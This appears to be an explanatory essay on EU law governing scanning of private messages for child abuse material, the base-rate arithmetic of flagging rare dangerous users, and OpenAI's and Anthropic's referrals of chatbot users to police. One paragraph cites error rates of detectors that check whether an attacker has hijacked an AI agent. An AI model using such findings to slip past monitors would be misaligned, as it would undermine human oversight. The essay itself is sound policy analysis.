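The EU's ePrivacy Directive of 2002 protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. Until December 2020 it didn't cover messaging apps, webmail or internet calls, so companies could scan these services for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) as long as they followed the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. A wider definition of "electronic communications service" then brought these services under the directive, and companies needed an exception to scan private messages, even voluntarily.

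Lawmakers created a temporary exception in 2021 and later extended it to 3 April 2026. Its replacement, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), acknowledges that voluntary scanning interferes with all users' privacy. Under its reasoning, companies can't justify scanning merely because they did it before the directive applied to them. According to Reuter's article *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026), on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, the companies that scan are Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo.

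### The 2022 proposal

On 11 May 2022 the Commission proposed a permanent law, the CSA Regulation, which its opponents call Chat Control. It would have let authorities issue "detection orders" requiring a particular service to search its users' content. Meister (2026) explains in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* that the proposal covered file-hosting companies as well as messaging services, and that it would have applied to all users of a service.

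The plan also covered encrypted services. A day after the Commission published it, ARTICLE 19's *Joint statement on the dangers of the EU's proposed regulation* (2022) warned that it would have "devastating impacts" on the security of communications. WhatsApp and Signal would have had to check messages on users' phones, as Apple had planned to do with photos. Apple was free to withdraw its scanner, but a company that received a detection order would have had to build one.

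### How compulsion fell away

In July 2023 more than 300 scientists from 32 countries published an open letter against the proposal, and the number of signatories later passed 450. The EU's home affairs commissioner, Ylva Johansson, wrote a response. Troncoso and Preneel (2023), who co-wrote the letter, complained in *Commissioner Johansson's response to scientists' online privacy concerns* that Johansson had answered statements they never made, and repeated that the technology wasn't ready.

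Parliament decided that year to accept detection orders only as a last resort, for a limited time and with a judicial authority's approval. The governments needed two more years to agree on their position. In July 2025 Denmark took over the Council presidency and put compulsory orders back into the draft, according to Agence Europe's *Child sexual abuse material*. Denmark soon narrowed the plan to images, videos and links, leaving out text and audio.

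Nearly 500 researchers from 34 countries objected to that draft in September 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*. CyberInsider quotes them as writing that no machine-learning algorithm can detect unknown CSAM "without committing a large number of errors", and that people could evade all known algorithms. They also thought that detecting known images among hundreds of millions of users would be too inaccurate, so they still objected even though the draft left out text and audio.

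In October the Danish presidency gave up compulsory scanning and proposed making voluntary scanning permanent, according to Namex's *The CHAT CONTROL proposal*. The governments adopted this as their negotiating mandate on 26 November. Shortly before, 18 academics had sent another letter, in which they welcomed the end of compulsory scanning on devices but warned that voluntary scanning was also dangerous, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts*.

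It's hard to say which opponents mattered most. The Czech Pirate Party's *Letter to Brunner* credits the resistance of several member states, while Breyer, the former Pirate MEP who commissioned the YouGov poll, credits widespread protests. Both could be right, because governments may resist a plan when their voters protest. Germany's government publicly ruled out untargeted scanning in 2025. The scientists' letter gave reluctant governments technical reasons to cite. Denmark changed course a month later, but that doesn't prove the letter was the cause.

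### The exception lapses and returns

The permanent law would not be ready by April 2026, so the Commission proposed extending the temporary exception by two years. On 11 March Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a shorter extension, to August 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online*. It also wanted to limit what companies could search for and to require judicial approval. The Council insisted on the Commission's version unchanged, and talks failed on 16 March, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026) reports.

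Ten days later Parliament rejected the extension by 311 votes to 228, and the exception expired on 3 April. Most MEPs had supported a limited extension two weeks earlier, so the rejection reflected disagreement over conditions more than opposition to all scanning.

Such a rejection would normally have ended the process. But Parliament's own president, Roberta Metsola, suggested that the governments send the text back for a second reading, according to EDRi's *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026). At a second reading, the Council's text passes unless an absolute majority of all MEPs (360 votes at the time) rejects or amends it. EDRi's figures for the votes of 9 July show how much this rule mattered.

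| Proposal | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject the exception | 314 | 276 | Failed |
| Allow scanning only of specific suspects | 322 | 255 | Failed |
| Forbid scanning for new images | 345 | 237 | Failed |
| Forbid scanning for grooming | 346 | 254 | Failed |

The vote on rejection took place in the last session before the summer break, and 112 MEPs didn't take part. Opponents therefore needed 360 of the 607 votes cast, or 59%, and got 52%.

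The final vote that day complicates EDRi's conclusion that Parliament has no majority for mass scanning. After MEPs passed an amendment exempting encrypted messages, a motion to reject the amended text lost by 276 to 286, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). Some MEPs seem to have been willing to accept untargeted scanning once it excluded encrypted messages.

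The governments accepted the amended text on 23 July. Breyer reports in *EU governments adopt return of Chat Control 1.0* that Hungary voted against it and Belgium abstained. Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 has applied since 31 July and is valid until 3 April 2028. It excludes any message "to which end-to-end encryption is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" extend the exclusion to client-side scanning.

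Under the new exception, companies may look for known images, new images and grooming, subject to several conditions:

- A person must confirm a suspected new image or case of grooming before the company reports it. Matches with known images don't need this check.
- Software that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to work out the substance of what people wrote.
- Companies must tell users clearly that they scan, and must delete data on suspected abuse within 12 months.
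- They must publish how much they scan, how many cases they find and how often each technology is wrong.

The first of these figures are due from February 2027, and the Commission's evaluation is due a year later, according to *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026), published on a Swedish campaign site.

### Four months without an exception

Child-protection groups expected the lapse to do immediate damage. Child Helpline International's *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026) presented a letter from more than 245 organisations and warned that companies would "no longer be able to detect" abuse material. The head of Europol, the EU's police agency, expressed grave concern about losing material for investigations. IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026) said more cautiously that companies would lose the "legal clarity"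 that enabled them to scan.

That wording may have been closer to what happened. In June, Meister reported that some of the big companies were still scanning, although this was now illegal, and linked to a statement by Google. The EPP Group, Parliament's largest conservative group, pushed for the exception's return, and its *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting* claims that as many as 55,000 reports of abuse went missing every day. Over the 118 days of the gap, that would amount to about 6.5 million reports, which is difficult to believe if the largest companies kept scanning.

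No public counts of reports from those months appear to exist that could settle this. The statistics due in 2027 may not help either, because companies are required to publish them only for scanning done under the new exception. If the big companies did keep scanning, the lapse mainly showed that they would take a legal risk, and it provides little evidence about what happens when scanning stops.

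### What the negotiators still dispute

By June 2026, negotiators on the permanent law had provisionally agreed to leave out encrypted content, but they still disagree about unencrypted private messages. The Council wants to let companies scan all their users' messages without requiring them to. Parliament wants to keep compulsory orders but limit searches to suspects.

A leaked German diplomatic cable of 18 November describes the split among governments. At least nine want to let companies search for known images, new images and grooming, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community. Several others would leave out grooming, and some would allow searches only for known images. Parliament's negotiators also accept searches only for known images and want a judge to approve each search in advance, Rudl (2026)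 reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

The case for scanning everyone is that it can find offenders whom nobody suspected, while a targeted search requires a suspect. The EPP Group says that up to 99% of abuse reports come from companies' voluntary searches. *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council therefore fears Parliament's plan would reduce detections. Governments also doubt that orders against suspects would add much, since the police can already demand a suspect's data from a company.

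Child-protection groups emphasise that the technology is established. In March 2026, ECLAG, a coalition of these groups, and DOT Europe, a technology industry association, called the existing systems "privacy-preserving" and asked MEPs not to weaken the exception's scope (ECLAG and DOT Europe, 2026). That description fits hash-matching well but grooming detection less well, because software has to look for patterns in conversations, including those of people who have done nothing wrong. France and Hungary nevertheless treat grooming detection as non-negotiable.

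France would also go further than the others on encryption. In a statement attached to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), it called the wording of the July exemption "very broad" and objected that the wording pre-empted an expert group on encryption. France still approved the text so that companies could resume sending reports.

Privacy groups argue that the results don't justify searching everyone's messages. EDRi's *We say no to Big Tech mass snooping on our messages* (2026) cites a Commission report in which 0.000002735% of scanned content was illegal, or about one item in 37 million. Almost everything the software examines is therefore innocent, but the search can still be worthwhile if each hit might help find an abused child.

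EDRi adds that leading tools are wrong "between 13 and 20% of the time". This probably means that 13 to 20% of their flags are mistaken. It can't mean that they flag that share of all innocent messages, because companies would then be flagging more than one message in eight.

Scientists object most strongly to the search for new images, which requires software to judge what a picture shows. Wilde (2026), in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems*, argues that the law should treat this search separately from matching known images, and that nobody should deploy it without a credible plan for testing it. Separating the two would be a natural compromise, since some governments and Parliament already agree on known images. But it would leave open whether companies may scan everyone's messages for known images.

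Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, also raised a legal objection, telling Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would fail in court. The Council's lawyers have called untargeted scanning of private communications unlawful, and they objected to this year's compromise on the same grounds, according to Meister. Lawmakers defended the interim exception partly by keeping it temporary, and its preamble contains a warning about "permanently" monitoring all users, so they will find it harder to defend the same practice in a permanent law.

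The Irish presidency, which leads the talks for the Council until the end of the year, has tried several ways to reach an agreement. One was to have companies write "search plans" describing their technology and safeguards. The plans would target parts of a service or, where possible, individual users, but even Germany's negotiators weren't sure what the term meant. The presidency also considered bypassing Parliament's negotiators and taking the talks to the leaders of its political groups. It denied having contacted those leaders.

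A draft leaked on 1 December reopened the question of encryption. Reuter reports that the presidency now wants to drop the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that companies could then scan messages on people's devices. The draft might also combine voluntary scanning of everyone with broader compulsory orders. Konstantin Macher of the campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this a "ridiculous" compromise, because the argument had been over whether to use mass surveillance or targeted measures.

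Nearly 600 scientists sent a new open letter before the governments' ambassadors met on 2 December, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). The negotiators are due to meet on 8 December. *Chat Control* (Alexandersson, 2026) cites an unnamed Brussels source who said Lithuania, which takes over the presidency in January, doesn't plan to put any effort into the law. Without a deal, the interim exception continues until April 2028.

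### What the opposition changed

The opponents' clearest success is that neither the Council nor Parliament now wants to force companies to scan all their users, although a law could still allow compulsory orders to scan narrower groups.

They have also done well on encryption, where lawmakers granted an exemption even though most people in the Commission's own poll had supported detection in encrypted messages. The July exemption denies companies a legal basis to start scanning those messages, at least until 2028. Breyer calls it symbolic because companies don't scan encrypted messages anyway, but France probably wouldn't have objected to a purely symbolic clause.

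The opponents have changed very little about whose messages companies can search. Companies can still search the unencrypted messages of people they have no reason to suspect, as they could in 2021. The lapse interrupted this permission for less than four months.

Opponents blocked compulsory scanning and the scanning of encrypted messages before either began, but they couldn't end the scanning that Google and Meta already did. Anyone who wanted to end it had to justify the possible loss of existing reports, while supporters of the new measures could only argue that they might produce more. The voting rules in July also favored the existing practice. If this pattern holds more widely, an AI company's monitoring will be easier to stop before launch than after a few years of results.

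### Whether the rules reach chatbots

The interim regulation doesn't mention AI chatbots. It covers "interpersonal communications services" such as messaging and webmail, which EU law defines in terms of exchanges between people. A conversation between one person and ChatGPT therefore probably falls outside the regulation, but a chatbot app that lets users message each other might be covered.

AI companies would have more freedom to scan if the EU's ePrivacy rules didn't cover chatbots. Roughly like messaging apps before December 2020, they would have to follow the GDPR but wouldn't need a special exception. If a man described abusing a child to a friend on an unencrypted messaging service, the company would need the exception to scan his message, but a chatbot's maker probably wouldn't need it to scan the same words typed to the chatbot. The permanent law could narrow this difference because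 it also covers companies that host users' files, which might include a chatbot service that stores uploaded images.

If lawmakers extended the interim rules to chatbots, the condition on scanning text would be the hardest to meet. Under it, messaging companies may use only software that can't work out the substance of what people write, but OpenAI's reasoning models examine conversations for meaning and context.

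## False alarms and the threshold for acting

A system that wrongly flags only one innocent user in a thousand can still be wrong about almost everyone it flags. People who plan attacks are so rare that even a tiny share of innocent users outnumbers them. The company then has to decide what to do about each flagged user, who is probably harmless.

### How rarity lowers precision

Precision, the share of flagged users whom a system flagged rightly, depends on three numbers. Prevalence (π) is the share of all users who really are planning violence. The detection rate (*d*) is the share of those people whom the system flags, and the false positive rate (*f*) is the share of innocent users whom it flags. Rightly flagged people make up *d*π of all users, and wrongly flagged people make up *f*(1 − π), so

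precision = *d*π / (*d*π + *f*(1 − π))

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning violence. Its classifier detects 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 planners and about a million innocent people, so only roughly one in 1,100 flagged users would be planning violence, a precision of 0.09%.

Suppose staff then review every flag, and keep 80% of the true ones and 1% of the false ones. That leaves 720 planners and about 10,000 innocent people. Precision has risen to nearly 7%, so about 14 in 15 of the people still flagged are innocent. The company has also missed 280 planners, 100 because the classifier didn't flag them and 180 because reviewers dismissed the flags.

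*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026), a paper on the tools US courts use to predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, uses a quicker way to do this calculation. The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, and each stage multiplies the odds by its ratio. In the invented example, the odds start at about one to a million. The classifier's ratio is 900 and the reviewers' is 80, so the odds rise to 72,000 to a million, or about 7%. To be right half the time, the two stages would need a combined ratio of about a million, 14 times what they have.

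Pollanen estimates that the courts' tools have ratios of only 2 to 6, although 2–5% of defendants are rearrested for violence, a far higher rate than in the example. A chatbot company may have better evidence because it can read a person's own account of a plan, but a combined ratio of 72,000 is still a generous assumption.

Pollanen also proves that rescaling a tool's scores doesn't help, because the same people stay at the top of the ranking. A company can flag only the highest scores, but it will miss more of the planners. Precision can also differ between groups. In Pollanen's simplified model, heavy policing gives innocent people more of the recorded "risk factors" that a tool counts. In one worked example, precision differs sixfold between two groups with the same rate of violence. Crime novelists might face a similar disadvantage with a chatbot's classifier, because their innocent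 conversations contain more of the content it is built to detect.

People tend to overlook how common a problem is when they interpret a warning about it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) illustrates this with a breast cancer test that detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women tested have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. A police officer who receives a report from an AI company could make the same mistake, especially if nobody explains how often such reports are wrong.

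### When a report is worth making

A 7% chance of danger may sound too low to justify calling the police, but that depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let *p* be the probability that a user is really dangerous, C_false the cost of reporting an innocent person, and C_miss the cost of failing to report a dangerous one. If the company reports the user, its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × C_miss. Reporting costs less when

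*p* × C_miss > (1 − *p*) × C_false

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed attack counts 99 times as much as a wrongful report, the threshold for reporting a user is a 1% probability of an attack, and it falls to 0.1% if a missed attack counts 999 times as much.

If the company in the example considers a missed attack 99 times as bad as a wrongful report, it should report all 10,720 people who remain after review, unless it knows more about them individually. It should decline to report them only if it considers a missed attack less than 14 times as bad. But even at 999 times as bad, it shouldn't send the classifier's flags straight to the police, because their precision of 0.09% is just below the 0.1% threshold.

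In practice, reviewers know more about each person, and the threshold applies to that person's own probability rather than the group's average. Someone who names a date and describes buying a gun is far more worrying than someone who pastes in violent song lyrics.

The formula also holds only if a report prevents the attack. If the police can stop only a fraction *r* of the attacks they hear about, the threshold becomes C_false / (C_false + *r* × C_miss). With a 99-to-1 weighting and *r* at 10%, the threshold rises from 1% to about 9%, and the average person in the reviewed group falls below it. Sending the police 10,000 false reports could reduce *r*, because they would have less time for each one.

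Some people will object to weighing a wrongful police search against a death. A company could instead borrow the legal standard "more likely than not", which Pollanen uses as a benchmark for detention. But that standard is a 50% threshold, which in the formula means that both errors count equally, and few people would accept that for a mass shooting. A police report should also arguably require less evidence than detention, because it starts an inquiry rather than taking away someone's liberty.

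Milder actions can have lower thresholds. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that when someone tries to find abuse material through ChatGPT, OpenAI said it would show a warning, remove the conversation and pause the person's access for 24 hours. The company said repeated violations could lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. A mistaken one-day pause does little damage, so weaker evidence can justify it, but it also does less than a harsher action to stop a determined offender.

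### The father who lost his Google account

In February 2021, a San Francisco father whom the *New York Times* called Mark photographed his toddler's swollen penis to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send photos before a video appointment, according to Kashmir Hill's story for the newspaper, *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022). Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, and Google reported Mark to the authorities without telling him.

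Google also disabled his account. He lost his phone plan and years of emails, contacts and photos, according to The Daily Beast's *Google Brought Cops Down on Dad Who Took Medical Pics*. That December he learned from a police letter that he had been investigated. An investigator had sought his searches, location history and messages, and every document, photo and video he had stored with Google, according to the blog Max Frequency's (2022) summary of Hill's story.

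The police found that Mark had committed no crime. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says that he sent Google their finding, but Google still refused to hear his appeal or restore his account. It also says that Google's employees had looked through his whole collection of family photos. Within a day of flagging Mark, Google flagged a father in Houston, also over medical photos of his child, and the police cleared him too. A Google spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that the company stood by its decisions, as quoted by the blogger Hasnain.

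Human review didn't prevent these mistakes. Mark's photos were innocent because the nurse had asked for them, which a reviewer couldn't see in the images. The invented example assumes that reviewers dismiss 99% of false flags. That is easier to believe when they can read the surrounding conversation and see that a threat comes from a thriller than when they are missing the same information as the software. Apple's abandoned scanner would have avoided the error with Mark's photos because it looked only for known images and required 30 matches.

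Google could defend the original report by arguing that missing an abused child is far worse than investigating an innocent father. But the police finding greatly reduced the probability that Mark was dangerous, so by the same formula Google should have given the account back, unless it had evidence that the police lacked. Google might reply that a photo can break its rules without being a crime. Even so, Mark suffered nearly all the harm from the error while Google lost one customer, so a company that counts only its own losses will set C_false too low.

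### How public anger moves the threshold

The company itself risks lawsuits, cancelled subscriptions and bad publicity, and these risks can change within days. The next table uses invented weights to show what happens to two users, one with a 0.5% chance of being dangerous and one with a 5% chance.

| Situation | C_false | C_miss | Threshold | User at 0.5% | User at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
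| Before any controversy | 1 | 99 | 1% | Don't report | Report |
| After anger over a missed attack | 1 | 999 | 0.1% | Report | Report |
| After anger over a police raid on an innocent family | 10 | 99 | 9.2% | Don't report | Don't report |

Every row has the same classifier, reviewers and two conversations, but whether the police hear about either person depends on which story was in the news.

OpenAI has faced pressure both to be careful about reporting users to the police and to report them. When it disclosed in 2025 that it might refer users to the police, the news site Futurism asked how it would guard against "swatters", who could pose as someone else and type threats into ChatGPT to get armed police to raid that person. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, most Canadians in the Angus Reid poll wanted a legal duty to report.

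These pressures are probably uneven. A missed attack becomes news on its own, while a wrongful report usually stays private unless the person contacts a journalist, as Mark did. Public anger may therefore push companies to report more people than the harms justify. But some of the increase in reporting after an attack can be reasonable, for example if the company learns that its reviewers had underestimated the danger.

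### How realistic the invented figures are

The best published error rates are for detecting child abuse images. In November 2026 OpenAI (2026) released an image classifier with a model card, a document that describes a model's training, performance and limits. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black people, and 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. The example's 90% detection rate is therefore near the top of this classifier's range. A plan for violence is probably harder to recognise than an abusive image. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for revealing the gap between racial groups, since other makers of such classifiers publish no model cards.

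OpenAI also estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. Its flags would therefore be about twice as likely to be right, since finding the same number in 52% as many flags multiplies precision by 1/0.52, or 1.9. Newsroom America reported that reviewers at fal, an early tester, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new CSAM, and that at invideo AI, another early tester, one flagged case in four led to a ban. Both figures are hundreds of times higher than the 0.09% in the example, but abuse images are probably much more common among those companies' uploads than planned attacks are among chatbot users, and fal's figure leaves out the less certain flags.

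Even a match with a known image can mislead. EFF cites 75 accounts that LinkedIn reported to European authorities in late 2021 after such matches. Manual review confirmed only 31 of them. EFF also cites a Facebook study of 150 reported accounts, which found that 75% had shared the images without malicious intent, for instance out of outrage. The software may have identified those images correctly, but the flags still gave the wrong impression of the people who shared them.

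The example's false positive rate of 0.1% looks optimistic next to research on security software. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested systems that check whether an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One detector flagged 84.7% of the attacked runs and 22.1% of the others, so if 2% of runs were attacks, 7.3% of its flags would be correct. For a second detector, 0.4% of flags would be correct if one run in a thousand were an attack. If 2% were attacks, the figure would be 11.7% when all the innocent runs were ordinary, but 3.9% when they were all hard to tell from attacks. The false positive rate a company measures on everyday chats could therefore be much lower than the rate for novelists or security researchers.

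OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports how well a free moderation tool detects threats and other violent content in text. The tool scored 0.637 for threatening harassment and 0.875 for violent content in general, where 1 is a perfect score. The measure summarises precision across different detection rates. The scores depend on how common each category was in the test data, so nobody can convert them into a false positive rate for a chatbot's users.

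Overall accuracy is even less informative about rare dangers. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for its moderation in the first half of 2025, when it removed about 27.8 million items. If 0.8% of those removals were mistakes, TikTok wrongly removed about 220,000 items. In the invented example, a system that never flagged anyone would be 99.9999% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 1,000 planners.

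Companies have published much less about how they detect planned violence. OpenAI calls its referral criteria "flexible" and gives no error rates or numerical threshold in its account of the process. It reported more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 without breaking down the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, similarly finds no published threshold behind two referrals by Anthropic. Even for child safety, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026 but doesn't show how many proved correct.

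To replace the invented inputs with real ones, an outsider would need the number of users flagged for violence, the share of flags that reviewers dismiss, the share of referrals in which the police find a real threat, and the number of dangerous users the system misses. A company could count the first two from its own records, and the police could help with the third. The fourth is much harder to estimate, because a random sample of a million users in the example would contain, on average, only one user planning an attack, and the company might not recognise that person. The company would learn about most of the users it missed only after an attack.

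Tests with staged conversations can reveal some misses earlier. The campaign group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's safeguards for teenagers with 450 prompts, and only two alerts went to parents, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputes the findings. Not every prompt necessarily called for an alert, so the detection rate isn't simply two in 450.

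Successful referrals are also hard to count. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the person may never have intended one. A company therefore gets little feedback on its estimates of *p*. But it chooses how to weigh the two errors against each other, and it could publish that weighting without measuring anything.

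## Reporting users to the police

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a long post about users in mental distress that explained when the company might report someone to the police. A small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others. If the reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company might refer the case to the police. It was not referring people who talked about harming themselves, because of the "uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

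Privacy alone can't justify reporting users who threaten others but not users who are suicidal, since a violent thought about a colleague is as private as a suicidal one. A better reason is that the colleague is in danger without having chosen it or knowing about it. Police can also make a suicidal crisis worse.

Many critics thought the police could also harm people in a mental health crisis who threatened others. Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, a summary of Futurism's coverage, describes readers' fears about sending heavily armed officers with little training in calming people down. It mentions a man police killed earlier that year after he became delusional while using a chatbot. Critics also asked how accurate the reviewers were and how OpenAI would locate users and recognise hoaxes.

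The news site heise online asked OpenAI whether it scanned every conversation, including those of paying subscribers who had opted out of training, but had received no answer when it published *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*. The article said it was also unclear whether OpenAI would tell the police in the user's country or in OpenAI's.

### Tumbler Ridge

Two months before that post, OpenAI had handled a case that later became notorious. Over several days in June 2025, a user in British Columbia described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's systems flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. Management decided against it, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account.

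The same person, by then 18, is suspected of killing eight people in the small town of Tumbler Ridge on 10 February 2026 before killing herself. The attack injured 27 others. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police afterwards. It said that in June the account had not met its threshold, which The Standard quotes as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". The Angus Reid survey on reporting chatbot users quoted the standard as "credible *and* imminent". A believable plan with no date would meet the threshold only under the first wording.

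Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa on 24 February. The Logic reported that the federal government threatened to legislate unless the company changed its practices, and that it reconvened an expert panel on online harms. Solomon told reporters that the government's approach to regulating AI had stayed the same but "the urgency has changed", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

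Two days after the meeting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, sent Solomon a letter. According to The Star's *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026), OpenAI would have reported the account under its "enhanced" referral protocol if it had discovered the account at the time of the letter. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the company would also notify the police of credible threats when the user had named no target or time.

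OpenAI disclosed in the letter that the suspect had opened a second ChatGPT account after the ban. The company promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to set up a direct contact point for Canadian police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). The second account weakens the case for treating a ban as a milder substitute for a report, because the company may lose track of the person it was worried about once it removes their account.

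It is unclear whether the shooting made OpenAI lower its threshold, because the timing of the change is uncertain. Global News asked exactly when the company had changed its criteria, and OpenAI did not answer similar questions. Anger over the shooting can explain the promises in the letter, which OpenAI said it was making in light of the tragedy, but it can't explain the looser criteria if the company adopted them in late 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised.

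The dispute continued after the apology. In July, British Columbia announced that it would take legal action over OpenAI's failure to report (Matabalan, 2026, *BC to pursue legal action against OpenAI*). At the start of September, witnesses to the shooting filed 30 new lawsuits. The province's premier, David Eby, alleged that these resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). On 21 September, Attorney General Niki Sharma announced that the province was suing OpenAI in California (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). The province accuses OpenAI of failing to notify the authorities about the suspect's chats (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

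Nobody disputes that OpenAI flagged the user's first account and didn't report it. It is harder to say whether OpenAI had a legal duty to report it, or whether a report would have prevented the attack eight months later. The police might have visited, found no crime and left, or they might have kept watch on the household. The dozen employees who argued about the account didn't know what would happen, so the danger was less obvious to them than it is in hindsight. To judge their decision fairly, a court would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed that summer and how many of those users went on to hurt anyone.

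Some of that evidence may be in documents that British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce. The commissioner's office said on 30 October that OpenAI had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). A company can have legitimate reasons to contest the scope of such an order, but while the challenge lasts, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's description of its threshold and on what employees told a newspaper.

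### More than 200 referrals

Also on 30 October, OpenAI disclosed that it had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" between July and September, or a little more than two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, lists what the announcement left out:

- the countries and agencies that received the referrals
- how many concerned a threat to a particular person
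- how many led to arrests or charges
- the total for any earlier quarter
- the number of users or conversations behind the figure

OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news stories as support. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, whom the authorities accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The Brazilian case partly resolves heise online's doubt about which country's police would be told.

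The farmer spent 54 days in custody. He was released on 13 August on condition that he wear an electronic bracelet and not approach his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, because they could show whether a user raised the subject unprompted or was answering a chatbot's leading question, and whether the two were writing a story.

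If those dates are right, the man was in custody by about 20 June, so OpenAI must have referred him before the third quarter began. The company's most serious example is therefore not one of the 200. The referral may well have prevented a murder, but the accusation is contested, and OpenAI has published nothing that shows how typical the case is.

Governments made 146 requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI therefore volunteered more cases to the police in three months than the number of requests for content it had received from governments in the previous six. Those requests had nearly doubled from the second half of 2025, when OpenAI received 75.

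In an emergency, governments can also ask for data without the usual legal process. OpenAI received ten such requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data once. It had good reason to be careful, since people have impersonated the police to obtain private data. When OpenAI reports a user on its own initiative, its own reviewers decide whether the danger is real, and no outside party has to convince them.

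OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymised examples and data on how well the safeguards work, but Rijo notes that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing figures for bans or for referrals by country.

### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic has reported users to the police in at least two cases that became public, one in San Francisco and a better-documented one in Florida. According to the Florida arrest report, a woman told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's software flagged the statements and a human review team read and reported them. Deputies arrested her at home without incident.

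A woman whom Anthropic reported to the police faces a second-degree felony charge under a Florida law on written threats of mass shootings or terrorism (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*). According to the sheriff, the woman later explained that she used AI like a "diary". Anthropic had not commented publicly when the story appeared, though its privacy policy allows such disclosures.

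Her explanation and the referral could both be reasonable. Someone can write a violent sentence in a diary to get rid of a feeling, and a reviewer who sees the sentence followed by news of a gun can't tell whether that has happened. On the threshold calculation, even a modest probability of violence would justify a call to the sheriff, though not necessarily a felony charge.

The Florida statute behind the charge applies to threats sent in a way that allows another person to view them. A private paper diary would not normally qualify. A chat with Claude might qualify only because Anthropic's staff can read flagged conversations, in which case the monitoring that detected the threat would also help make it a crime. A court could avoid this result by requiring that the writer meant for someone to see the threat.

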